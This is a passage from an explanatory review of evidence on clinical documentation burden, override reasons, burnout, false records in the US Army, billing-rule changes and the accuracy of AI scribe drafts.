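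If, as the first of these results suggests, acceptance falls by 30% with each reminder, the number accepted per visit is proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ, where n is the number of reminders. This comes to 0.98 for two reminders, 1.03 for three, 0.96 for four and 0.84 for five. Beyond three, an extra reminder would reduce the total number that clinicians accept, and the median clinician in the study already received 3.2. This calculation assumes that the extra reminders cause the fall in acceptance, but Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians rather than adding reminders and watching the same people respond. Doctors who see sicker patients get more reminders and may have better reasons to put some off.

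The lack of a workload effect also doesn't rule out an effect of time pressure. The study measured workload in visits per year, but documentation burden depends on the time available. A part-time doctor who rushes through 15 visits in a morning counts as less busy by this measure than a full-time colleague with an easy schedule.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation in the six new reminders they could follow for long enough, but they cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Neither result tests Turan's formula, which describes a decline within one session. The effect of repeated alerts looks more like the dilution in Takáts's crying-wolf model.

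Clinicians are often right to dismiss an alert. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 drug alerts in an emergency department (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had chosen the drugs because doctors often dismissed their alerts, so the figure for all alerts is probably higher. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating dismissal with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care, since the clinician may have seen a duplicate or known of an exception.

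Doctors who dismiss an alert may still follow its advice. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, analysed 1,243 alerts from a randomised trial in patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts and signed few of the orders they offered. Yet 49.9% of the patients whose doctors saw the alerts received treatment in line with the advice, compared with 34.6% of the others. Some doctors apparently closed the alert and acted on the advice later, so anyone relying on a log of clicks would have wrongly concluded that they ignored it.

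### Checking the reasons

Many systems require clinicians to give a reason when they override a warning, which is nearly what the recruiter's employer asks of her. The reasons are often uninformative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where doctors had to choose a reason from a menu. In 38% of cases they chose "No Overridden Reason Selected", and in another 43% "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. A few typed a reason instead, but 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

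Even so, two pharmacists who reviewed 307 of the overrides judged 79% of them appropriate, though only 43% of those for warnings about newly recorded drug allergies. The 79% isn't the rate for the hospitals as a whole, because the sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, while duplicate-drug warnings made up 80% of all alerts. Most of the reasons on file explained nothing, so an auditor who had only those reasons could not have told the good decisions from the bad ones.

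Other researchers have checked whether clinicians' specific reasons for overriding warnings were true. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined drug interaction warnings in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers selected the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and read the patients' charts to check, for example, whether a doctor who had promised to monitor a patient later ordered the test. For *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), reviewers checked intensive care cases in which clinicians had dismissed a warning as inaccurate.

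Some systems require clinicians to enter a fact about the patient instead of a reason for disagreeing. *Examining clinical decision support integrity* (Gupta and Raja, 2014) studied emergency doctors who had to type in the result of a blood test for clots before ordering a scan, and compared the typed values with the laboratory's. *Evaluation of antimicrobial orders with expanded indication for use* (Carlone, Wesolowski and colleagues, 2026) checked the source of infection that prescribers had to select from a menu when ordering antibiotics in hospital. *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders on accurate tracking* (Oertli, Staub and colleagues, 2024) checked entries from a similar menu in walk-in clinics.

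| Required entry | Evidence that researchers compared it with | Entries supported | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | Tests ordered afterwards | 43 of 121 (36%) | Slight and colleagues |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | Later doses and tests | 21 of 35 (60%) | Slight and colleagues |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | Time since the patient started the newer drug | 63 of 78 (81%) | Slight and colleagues |
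| "Inaccurate warning" | Chart review | 61 of 93 (66%) | *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts* |
| Blood test result | Laboratory value | 1,175 of 1,296 (91%) | Gupta and Raja |
| Source of infection, hospitals | Prescriber's notes | 475 of 500 (95%) | Carlone and colleagues |
| Reason for antibiotic, walk-in clinics | Diagnosis in the visit note | 613 of 644 (95%) | Oertli and colleagues |

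Override reasons that promised later action did worst. A doctor who clicks "will monitor" may mean it and then forget, so an honest record of an intention can mislead anyone who reads it as a record of monitoring. Slight and colleagues chose the clinicians who overrode the most alerts, and typical clinicians may keep more of their promises. In the kidney disease trial, 89% of the overrides came with a statement of what the doctor would do later, such as repeating the blood pressure measurement or reviewing the chart. Samal and colleagues did not report how many of the doctors then did it.

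Clinicians recorded facts they already knew much more accurately, and the antibiotic menus are good evidence that compulsory fields don't always fill up with inaccurate entries. Prescribers could choose "other" and type whatever they liked, but they did so in only 3% of the hospital orders, and Carlone and colleagues found no sign that they used it to get past the question. Prescribers need to have an infection in mind to choose the drug, so an honest answer takes only a click or two. Doctors give an override reason after they have made up their minds, and the true reason may be "this warning is always wrong", which few menus offer.

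However, both 95% figures measure how often two records agree with each other. The same clinician usually writes the note and picks from the menu, so a doctor who wants to justify an antibiotic for a cold can enter "sinusitis" in both places. Only a recording or an examination of the patient could show whether the diagnosis was right. Carlone and colleagues also cite a review of 14 earlier studies in which the median agreement was 78%, so their result is higher than usual.

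The blood test is a stricter comparison because the laboratory value doesn't depend on the doctor. Of the 121 wrong entries, 55 prevented an alert. Some doctors may have typed a convenient number, as the health workers in Rwanda did with breathing rates, but simple slips would also have prevented some alerts.

How the question is asked may also affect accuracy, though the evidence conflicts. The systematic review *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* describes one study in which accuracy fell with each extra reason offered, and prescribers typed nonsense to get around the system for approving antibiotics. In another study, prescribers who picked a reason from a list were less accurate than those who typed their own, even though their choice of medicine improved. A short menu is quick to use, but if the true reason isn't on it, the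 prescriber has to pick a wrong one or leave the menu.

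## Surveys and interviews on burnout and false entries

Researchers have often tested whether paperwork burns clinicians out, lately with measured workloads, but hardly anyone has tested whether burnout makes medical records less accurate. A common explanation for bad records depends on both claims, and each needs separate evidence.

### How researchers measure burden and burnout

The Maslach Burnout Inventory, the best-known burnout questionnaire, separately scores emotional exhaustion, depersonalisation (a detached attitude to the people one works with) and the sense of personal accomplishment. *The Effect of Burnout on Medical Errors and Professionalism* explains that, by convention, a high score for exhaustion or depersonalisation counts as burnout.

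Documentation burden has no such standard questionnaire. In *A Preliminary Conceptual Framework of Clinical Documentation Burden*, Doherty, Kazley and colleagues (2025) tried to work out what one should contain. They surveyed 61 American clinicians, mostly nurse practitioners, who reported spending an average of 3.1 hours a shift on notes. The clinicians rated their agreement with eleven statements about a documentation task, such as "This task feels unnecessary", on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, on the theory that each group reflects one underlying thing. They found three groups, about how hard the software was to use, how much mental effort the task took, and whether the task was worth doing. When rating the task they found most burdensome, clinicians agreed more that it took excessive mental effort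 (an average score of 4.4) than that it was unnecessary (3.0).

The questionnaire measures how burdensome the work feels, not how long accurate record-keeping would take, so a recruiter who clicks through her prompts without reading them may report little burden.

Doherty and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.31 between mental effort and burnout, but they measured burnout with one open question rather than a burnout questionnaire. They asked whether documentation demands affected the person's emotional well-being at work and counted a yes as burnout. Anyone who says yes is already blaming documentation, so this measure will correlate somewhat with other complaints about it. Poor usability had a correlation of 0.19 with burnout, which was not significant, but with 61 people a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant. The study is therefore too small to rule out a link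 between poor usability and burnout. The survey also had 111 questions, and more than a quarter of the eligible people who opened it gave up, perhaps including some of the busiest.

### Does more work in the record system raise burnout?

If a survey asks about workload and burnout at the same time, an exhausted person may describe an ordinary workload as a heavy one. Hospital software logs when each clinician opens a chart, writes a note or places an order, so researchers can measure workload from the logs and use the survey only for burnout.

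Lou, Lew and colleagues used these logs to follow 75 first-year doctors at an American teaching hospital for six months (*Temporal Associations Between EHR-Derived Workload, Burnout, and Errors*, 2022). The doctors changed assignments every four weeks and had little control over their schedules, so their workload changed for reasons unrelated to their mood. At the end of each assignment, they filled in a questionnaire that scored their burnout over the previous two weeks from 0 to 4. The researchers matched 337 of these questionnaires with almost nine million logged actions.

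Burnout scores were higher after busier months. The model predicts that a doctor who spends 123 hours a month in the record system will score 0.12 points higher than one who spends 54.5 hours (95% interval 0.02 to 0.23). Seeing 7.1 patients a day instead of 4.9 adds 0.13 points. Both effects are small, since a doctor's score typically moved by 0.3 points from one month to the next.

The study is better evidence about workload in general than about paperwork. Time in the record system includes reading test results and ordering drugs. Time spent reading charts was significantly associated with burnout, but time spent writing notes per patient was not, so the researchers dropped note-writing time from the final model. The total hours may still reflect some effect of writing, but the study doesn't show that writing is the cause.

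Shah, De Arrigunaga and colleagues (2024), in *Cumulated time to chart closure*, looked at how long 305 doctors took to finish their records and found that 42% had burnout. Of the measures from the record system, only this delay was still associated with burnout after adjustment (odds ratio 1.42, interval 1.00 to 2.01). But burnout may cause the delay rather than result from it, since burned-out doctors may put off their notes. Trials that reduce the work are a better test. Burnout does seem to ease after clinics introduce AI scribes, although Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, rate most of that research as weak.

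### Do burned-out clinicians keep worse records?

Burned-out doctors report making more mistakes, but there is much less evidence that they actually make more. *The relationship between resident burnout and safety-related and acceptability-related quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a study by Fahrenkopf and colleagues that measured errors through both residents' own reports and clinical records. Residents with burnout reported more errors over the past month than other residents did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in the errors identified from clinical records.

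*Healthcare workers' sustainable employability in relation to quality of care* summarises earlier reviews and shows that the wider evidence is mixed. Four reviews linked burnout to more safety incidents. Two others found the link only for errors clinicians reported themselves, not for errors researchers found by auditing charts.

A burned-out doctor may judge her own work more harshly, or remember more of what went wrong, without making more errors than her colleagues. Tiredness from another cause could also produce both burnout and errors. *Association of physician burnout with perceived EHR work stress* found more burnout among doctors who slept less than six hours a night. *Assessment of Physician Sleep and Wellness, Burnout, and Clinically Significant Medical Errors*, a survey of 7,538 doctors, found that those with the worst sleep problems had about twice the odds of reporting a serious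 error, even after adjusting for burnout. A cross-sectional survey, which questions everyone once, can adjust for sleep if it asks about it, but it can't show whether burnout, poor sleep or errors came first.

Chart audits may also miss errors caused by burnout, because auditors find errors by reading the record. If burnout makes doctors leave things out or record checks they never did, their charts could look more accurate than they are.

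Lou and colleagues counted orders that a doctor placed for one patient, cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for another patient, a measure that needs neither self-report nor chart audits. About three quarters of such events are orders for the wrong patient. The rate of these events was 1.20 times as high for each extra point of burnout. With only 35 events, the 95% interval ran from 0.76 to 1.89, which is compatible with a slightly lower rate or a much higher one.

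This study measured both links, so we can combine them. An extra 68.5 hours a month in the record system would raise burnout by 0.12 points, which would increase wrong-patient orders by about 2% (1.20 to the power 0.12). With both effects at the top of their intervals, the increase would be about 15%. So even if the common explanation is right, burnout may account for only a small part of any harm a heavy workload does to accuracy. Rushing could do far more harm, and people can rush without being burned out.

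Wrong-patient orders are wrong entries, but they are weak evidence of whether notes describe what happened. Mangory, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of burnout among physicians on observed adverse patient outcomes*, found only 11 studies that compared burnout with observed harm, and those concerned harm to patients rather than errors in paperwork. *The Effect of Burnout on Medical Errors and Professionalism* measured whether residents finished their records on time, but not whether the records were accurate. Nobody seems to have compared notes by burned-out and other clinicians with recordings of the visits.

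The closest substitute is a study of tiredness, *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* (Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan, 2023). It used notes from 129,228 emergency visits to train a model to distinguish doctors who had worked at least five of the past seven days from those on their first shift in a week. Given one note from each group, the model would pick the tired doctor's note about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. It also gave higher fatigue scores to notes written on overnight shifts or after a doctor had seen many patients. A language model could guess the next word more easily in the tired doctors' notes.

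A doctor who relies on stock phrases would write predictable notes, but predictable notes aren't necessarily inaccurate. Hsu and colleagues found some sign that doctors do worse work when they write such notes. When a doctor's notes scored one standard deviation higher for fatigue, the share of her heart attack tests that found anything was 18% lower. The number of days she had worked had no such relationship with the test results. The model also scored AI-written notes 17% higher for fatigue than doctors' notes. Software doesn't get tired, so the score must partly reflect bland wording, whatever the cause.

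### When more time means more care

*Association Between Electronic Health Record Time and Quality of Care Metrics* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2022) found that, among 291 primary care doctors in two Massachusetts hospital networks, those who averaged more time per day in the record system had a larger share of patients who met some standard care targets. For each extra 15 minutes a day, the share of diabetic patients with controlled blood sugar was 0.58 percentage points higher, the share of patients with controlled blood pressure was 0.52 points higher, and the share of women with up-to-date breast screening was 0.28 points higher. The associations were largest for time spent on messages, and there were none for cholesterol treatment or diabetes screening. These results suggest that documentation does more than take doctors away from their patients.

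Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that the extra time may reflect thoroughness. A doctor who reads old results before a visit and sends follow-up messages afterwards will log more minutes than one who does neither. They also cite a study in which family doctors who reported some burnout generally had lower rates of avoidable hospital admissions, perhaps because the conscientious habits that tire doctors also help their patients.

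The extra minutes on notes seemed to matter most for doctors who spent half their working time or less on patient care. The table shows the difference in each target, in percentage points, for every extra 15 minutes a day.

| Target | Half their time or less on patient care | More than half |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar under control | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Blood pressure under control | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Breast screening up to date | 0.86 | 0.23 |

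Only the difference for blood sugar is clearly too large to be due to chance. It could mean that part-time doctors use extra time to do the job better, while full-time doctors mostly use it to clear a backlog. But the study used averages from a single year, so it can't show that giving a doctor more time would improve anything. It also used the record itself to measure the targets, so a doctor who enters every result may score better without treating anyone differently.

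These results are consistent with the idea that too much required documentation harms accuracy, because time spent and burden are different things. A manager who measured burden by logged minutes would conclude that a recruiter who approves everything unread has an easier job than one who reads each prompt, and might wrongly believe that the burden had been reduced.

### Mistakes that patients find in their notes

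Many American patients can now read their visit notes online and check them against their own memory of the visit. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) surveyed patients at three American health systems. Of 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had at some time found a mistake other than spelling. Of those, 42.3% considered it serious.

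The 21.1% is a share of patients, not of notes. Among patients who had read one note in the past year, 9.9% had found a mistake, compared with 27.0% of those who had read four or more. Only 21.7% of the invited patients answered the survey, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to reply.

The researchers sorted 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. Patients most often disputed a diagnosis or their medical history. In 24 cases they disputed the physical examination, and some of these patients said the doctor had recorded an examination that never took place. In another 24, patients said the record described conversations that had not happened, such as a discussion of the risks of an injection. Berdahl and colleagues found these same kinds of unsupported entry when they shadowed emergency doctors.

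Later surveys differ widely on how many patients notice errors in their records. In *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 17.8% of 445 patients had noticed errors. In a Swedish national survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, 50.7% of the 3,131 mental health patients had found an error and 34.8% an omission. About four in ten patients who found a problem did nothing about it, so a hospital that counts correction requests will miss much of what patients notice.

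Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund (2026), in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, read 1,655 comments that patients in one Swedish region had attached to their notes for staff to see. In 590 comments (35.7%), patients disputed, corrected or added to the record. One wrote that the problem was in the left foot, not the right. Only 659 patients in a region of about 400,000 people left comments, and they had to switch the function on each time they logged in. The comments therefore show what motivated patients object to, but they can't be used to estimate how often notes are wrong.

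Patients can also be mistaken. A doctor may have examined a patient's breathing just by watching, and the patient may not have realized it. A disagreement over a psychiatric diagnosis isn't always an error in the note. Patients probably also miss many errors, since nearly half the notes in the veterans' clinics contained something that the transcript did not confirm. None of these surveys recorded how busy or burned out the writer was, so they add to the evidence that notes contain errors but don't help explain why.

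### When the required hours don't exist

Some false records can be explained by a lack of time, without any appeal to psychology. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), by two professors at the US Army War College, describes what happened when the army required more than its officers had time to do. It cites a 2002 study which found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days each year. Ten years later, army inspectors visited 16 sites and found none where companies could complete every mandatory task before deployment.

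For the commanders, the burden is 297 ÷ 256, or 1.16. Whenever burden is above 1, some of the required work can't be done in the time available:

smallest share of the work left undone = 1 − (1 ÷ burden)

This gives 14% for the commanders and 34% for the recruiter, whose burden is 1.51. These are shares of time, not of records. The recruiter is 51 minutes short each day. She could make that up by skipping 102 of the typed reasons for approvals, or by faking three sign-offs, the incident note and ten reasons. The second option damages far fewer records, but probably more important ones.

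The limit assumes that nobody works longer hours, does two tasks at once or finds a faster way to do them properly. Under those assumptions, it applies to everyone. Turan's tired reviewer would do better after a rest, but a rested, honest and highly trained commander still has only 256 days. Whether the missing work leads to a false record or an honest gap depends on what happens to people who report that they didn't do it, and Wong and Gerras argue that army officers could seldom do so without bad consequences.

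They held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to colonels, and heard about every kind of failure described for the recruiter:

- **Missing entries.** Every contact with the enemy required a slide presentation, so some people didn't report the contact.
- **Unsupported entries.** One squad had its smartest member take an online course nine times, to get a certificate for each soldier.
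- **Copied text.** A captain with four hours between missions reused old presentations for similar incidents.
- **Signatures without a check.** Three people signed forms each year to confirm regular counselling sessions that had rarely taken place.

Staff officers at the Pentagon said they knew the resulting data were unreliable. Honest reports also lost their value because nobody could tell them from false ones.

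Wong and Gerras collected testimony and give no rate of false reports. They also pressed officers who gave vague answers, which may have encouraged some to exaggerate. But the pressing drew out admissions that a questionnaire would have missed. Officers typically began by denying that they had ever reported anything false, and started to admit it after about 20 minutes. If people who supervise AI agents are similar, a short anonymous survey on whether they read what they approve will understate how often they don't.

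Some of the stories describe false entries that lack of time doesn't explain. Soldiers going on leave filled in a travel safety form by clicking the answers they knew were expected, although honest answers would have taken little longer. Officers tended to rate allied forces low when an American unit arrived and high when it was about to leave. This made the unit look successful, and cutting the paperwork would not remove that motive.

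Wong and Gerras also think that impossible requirements lead officers to sign falsely even where they could sign honestly. An officer may feel guilty the first time, but after many repetitions the signature becomes just a way to get through the bureaucracy. If that is right, accuracy may not recover as soon as an employer reduces the load. The only evidence is what officers said about themselves, and Wong and Gerras did not track the same people before and after a reduction.

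They advise limiting new requirements and letting leaders accept reports of less than full compliance. They suggest that a commander might aim for 100% everywhere but be satisfied when subordinates report 85% in some areas. By the 2002 figures, a company could honestly have completed at most 86% of its required training.

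## Trials and rule changes that cut documentation work

If heavy record-keeping makes records less accurate, removing some of that work should make them more accurate. American medicine has reduced documentation work on a large scale, first by relaxing a billing rule and then by having AI draft the notes, and some hospitals have dropped entries that nurses had to make. Most of the researchers who followed these changes measured time spent and note length, and few compared the notes with what had happened.

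### The billing rule of 2021

On 1 January 2021, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services stopped paying doctors more for an office visit because they had recorded more of the patient's history or a fuller physical examination. Payment now depends on how difficult the medical decisions were or how much time the doctor spent. Doctors must still take a suitable history and do a suitable examination, but they earn nothing extra by listing body systems, the part of the note where Berdahl and colleagues found many unsupported entries.

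Doctors changed their billing immediately after the rule change, but across all specialties their notes stayed as long as before and took as long to write. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes these results from a study of more than 300,000 clinicians who used software from Epic, the leading American supplier of medical record systems. Dermatologists billed 34% of their visits at the second-highest level after the change, up from 22%.

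The notes did not shrink later, either. *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’*, a study by Epic's own researchers (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues, 2023), analysed 1.7 billion outpatient notes. Between May 2020 and April 2023, the average note grew from 4,628 characters to 5,002, while the average writing time fell from 5.4 minutes to 4.8. Clinicians were producing about 22% more text per minute, which left them less time to check each line. But the study had no comparison group, and it began in the first months of the Covid pandemic, when office visits were not typical. Sam Butler, a doctor who worked on the study, suspects the fall in writing time was a fluke, according to the Journal of AHIMA's *Despite Clinical Documentation Changes, Note Bloat Remains*.

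*Physician Electronic Health Record Use* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023) followed 18,392 doctors in four specialties on a rival record system and found only small savings. A year after the rule change, the doctors spent 6.6 to 16.2 seconds less on documentation per visit, which came to about 11 minutes a week for a typical family doctor in the study. Writing time had already been slowly falling before 2021, so the change may not have caused even that saving. The agency had predicted a saving of only 19 seconds per visit.

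### Why the old notes survived

The Penn LDI post suggests that clinicians need time to change a writing style they developed over years of practice. Butler blames their training, which taught a generation of doctors that a long note was the surest way to be paid in full. Many may still doubt that insurers will accept a short one. Church (2022) describes having this worry in *E/M Coding Since the 2021 Changes*. He is a family doctor who advises on billing codes for his professional academy, so he knew the new rules far better than most of his colleagues. He still feared audits, and his notes looked much the same for the first few months before he gradually trimmed them.

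Templates can also outlast a rule because inserting their text takes the writer no effort, while removing it takes time. Bartelt and colleagues found that organisations whose notes got shorter had cut back on copying and on tools that insert text, while copying had increased in organisations whose notes got longer. Copying may also preserve old habits, since a doctor who starts from last year's note keeps whatever last year's rule required.

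Shorter notes don't necessarily save time. *I had not time to make it shorter* (2023) examined data on 130,079 doctors from early 2021 and found that 15,647 had shortened their notes, 15,417 had cut their writing time, and only 6,793 had done both. Doctors who shortened their notes mostly removed pasted and templated text, which had taken them little time to insert. Those who saved time typed 27.3% less and used 21.1% more text from other staff. Removing ready-made text seems more likely to improve accuracy, because it gets rid of sentences that nobody wrote for that visit, but the study didn't test this.

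Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, surveyed 87 primary care doctors in San Francisco, and 84% reported spending less time and effort on the review of systems. Yet documentation time recorded by the software fell by only about a minute per visit, from 31.6 to 30.4 minutes, and the doctors who reported more relief hadn't clearly saved more time. The researchers think the mental effort of complying may have dropped even though the time barely changed. That is plausible, because a sentence declaring all other systems negative takes only a second to insert, but the doctor had to remember that the bill depended on it. The survey may also have encouraged reports of relief, because it named the rule change and asked about its effects, and the medical centre had trained the doctors in the new rules.

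None of this shows whether the notes became more accurate. If billing caused the unsupported entries, they should have become rarer in office notes since 2021, at least among doctors who cleaned up their templates. Researchers could test this by shadowing doctors again, as Berdahl and colleagues did, but not by counting the characters in notes.

### Entries that hospitals deleted

A hospital group in Hawaii stopped requiring nurses to make an hourly record that they had checked on each patient. The hospitals had added the entry to monitor whether these rounds were taking place, but nurses were just choosing the first item on the list, according to the trade magazine For The Record. Epic, which supplied the software, describes this as rote clicking that didn't always match the care provided. The group estimates that removing the entry saved more than 1,700 nursing hours a month across four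 hospitals.

The estimate is hard to reconcile with Epic's description of the entry as a single click. If each click took two seconds, 1,700 hours a month would mean hourly rounds on about 4,250 patients, day and night. At 20 seconds per entry, it would mean about 425 patients, which is more believable for four hospitals. Either way, deleting the row made the remaining record more accurate by removing unreliable entries. The hospitals lost little information, since the row could not show whether a nurse had been in the room. They would need another way to check that, such as observation.

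Other hospitals have removed far more. A conference poster from Vizient (2023), a company that works with hospitals on performance, reports the removal of 748 groups, rows and options from nurses' charts. Nurses then spent 15% less time actively filling in these charts in intensive care and 22% less on ordinary acute wards. Part of the saving came from "charting by exception", in which a nurse writes details only about abnormal findings and marks the rest as within defined limits. But one mark covers several findings, much like the doctors' sentence about all other systems, so a nurse who skipped part of the assessment can make the same mark as one who did all of it.

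Denver Health removed 28 rows and 123 possible values from one part of its nursing record. Healthcare IT News' *Denver Health nurses gain big efficiencies redesigning Epic EHR workflow* reports that documentation became more than ten minutes faster and that timely entries increased by 9.4%. Timely entries should be more accurate because nurses don't have to reconstruct the shift from memory. But the hospital was also campaigning for nurses to make entries on time, so the shorter forms may not have caused the increase. These figures all come from hospitals reporting on their own projects, which they considered successful.

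### How an AI scribe writes a note

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the stages. A microphone turns the sound into digital data, and speech recognition turns the data into a transcript, usually with a guess at who said what. A language model then rewrites the transcript as a draft medical note, which the doctor edits and signs.

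Each stage works only from the previous stage's output. If the doctor feels a lump and doesn't mention it, the language model can't include it. If the software attributes the doctor's question about chest pain to the patient, the draft may list chest pain as a symptom. The model can also make its own mistakes, such as turning a possible diagnosis into a definite one. Kuhn warns that the drafts' smooth prose may discourage the scrutiny needed to find these errors.

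### How much time the scribes save

The best evidence on time comes from a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues (2025), which gave 238 doctors one of two AI scribes or neither. Two reviews disagree about its results. Kuhn reports a modest reduction in time per note with one product and no clear improvement in burnout, exhaustion or task load with either. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reports that task load scores fell by 39.9 points with one product and 31.7 with the other, and that exhaustion also fell significantly. The trial is decent evidence that one product saved a little time. But the two summaries can't both be fair, so it would be unwise to base any claim about burnout on the trial until someone resolves the disagreement.

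A much larger study, which Kuhn also summarises, compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five academic medical centres. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation. Their total time in the record system fell by only 13.4 minutes, so they may have spent slightly longer on other tasks there. They saw about one extra patient every two weeks, and their after-hours work did not change significantly. The clinicians chose whether to adopt the tool, so other differences between the groups could explain some of these results.

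Results were more favorable in simulations. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took up 36.3% of a simulated visit when clinicians did it by hand and 11.2% when they used an AI scribe, but even these visits were not significantly shorter overall.

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of surveyed clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. But the study had no comparison group, and the tool's novelty could have affected answers given after only a month. Combining many such studies doesn't remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues estimated in a meta-analysis that AI documentation tools reduced workload and burnout by 0.71 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but they classed none of their 23 studies as randomised.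 The 2026 meta-analysis estimated that documentation time fell by 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval that runs from a large saving to a moderate increase.

### Less copying in the emergency department

AI scribes might also improve accuracy by giving doctors less reason to paste in old text. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 emergency departments in one American health system. About half of the 329 clinicians used a scribe, and all of them also wrote some notes without one. Text carried forward from earlier records appeared in 9.4% of the AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of the others.

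The researchers suggest that this may make notes more accurate, but acknowledge that they didn't check the notes for errors, omissions or invented content. There are reasons to expect only a small benefit. Copied text had only a weak link to errors in the intensive care notes that Grattan and colleagues checked. Clinicians also chose which visits to use the scribe for, and if they picked patients who could describe their own medical history, those notes may have needed less old text anyway.

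With the scribe, clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note but took about as long to revise the software's draft as they did to revise their own, a median of 19.2 minutes compared with 18.4. These figures exclude the time clinicians spent composing their own first drafts, so the scribe may still have saved time overall.

Clinicians' average rating of their workload fell from 72 to 32 on a 100-point scale. This large drop is weak evidence of an improvement because only 25 clinicians responded before the change and 15 after it, the two groups were mostly different people, and all 15 in the second group were using the scribe.

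### Errors in the drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 doctors in California who tried an AI scribe for two months in 2024. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes, and the doctors rated 356 of them for errors, usually on the day of the visit. Kuhn summarises two studies that used simulated visits instead, one by Biro and colleagues and one by Anderson and colleagues.

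| Study | What the researchers examined | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts, rated by the doctors who had seen the patients | Omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, misused remarks from the visit in 9.3% |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 drafts of simulated visits, from two products | At least one error in 70%, with an average of 2.9 per draft |
| Anderson and colleagues | Key facts from 14 simulated visits, on five products | 26.3% of the facts missing or wrong |

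The doctors in California probably found fewer errors because they counted an omission only if they remembered the information and would have put it in the note themselves. Researchers who run a simulation know what was said, so they can find things that a busy doctor has forgotten. Biro and colleagues also designed their study to bring out different types of error, so their 70% may be higher than the rate in ordinary practice.

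About three quarters of the errors that Anderson and colleagues found were omissions, so the scribes left out about 20% of the key facts and got about 6% wrong. On the Australian surgical rounds, interns left out 28.3% of major points and recorded 4.1% wrongly. The two studies used different kinds of visit and different lists of facts, so they can't show whether scribes or interns do better, but both groups left out far more than they got wrong. Direct comparisons between scribes and people have had mixed results. In the South African hospital described earlier, handwritten notes contained far more serious errors than an AI system's, whereas a study of 97 visits that Kuhn summarises found that AI notes were more thorough than specialists' but more likely to contain invented information.

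Most of the errors in California were minor. One draft, for example, attributed the doctor's comment to the patient. But 19 of the 356 rated drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected, such as a statement that the patient had diabetes when she didn't. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had an error that serious. A doctor who usually finds nothing worse than an awkward phrase would still need to read every draft closely to catch the serious errors.

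### What doctors change, and why

In the 960 pilot notes for which the vendor supplied data, doctors typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. The unchanged notes don't prove carelessness, because about two thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problem and all 143 could have been fine as they were. But editing varied widely between doctors, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Specialty explains some of this difference, since ear, nose and throat doctors edited much more than family doctors, but some doctors probably also read more closely than others.

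Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with the final text in 200 notes from another Californian medical centre. They sorted 713 edits, many of which changed several things at once. Clinicians mostly changed medical content:

- 40.0% of the edits concerned tests, procedures or other orders.
- 30.3% concerned symptoms.
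- 27.3% concerned medication. In one example, a draft prescribed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug, and the clinician changed this to 500 mg.
- Only 7.2% concerned tone or how certain the note sounded.

These clinicians were clearly reading for substance. But the sample included only edited notes, so the figures don't measure how often clinicians sign a draft unread. Edits also show only the problems the clinician noticed.

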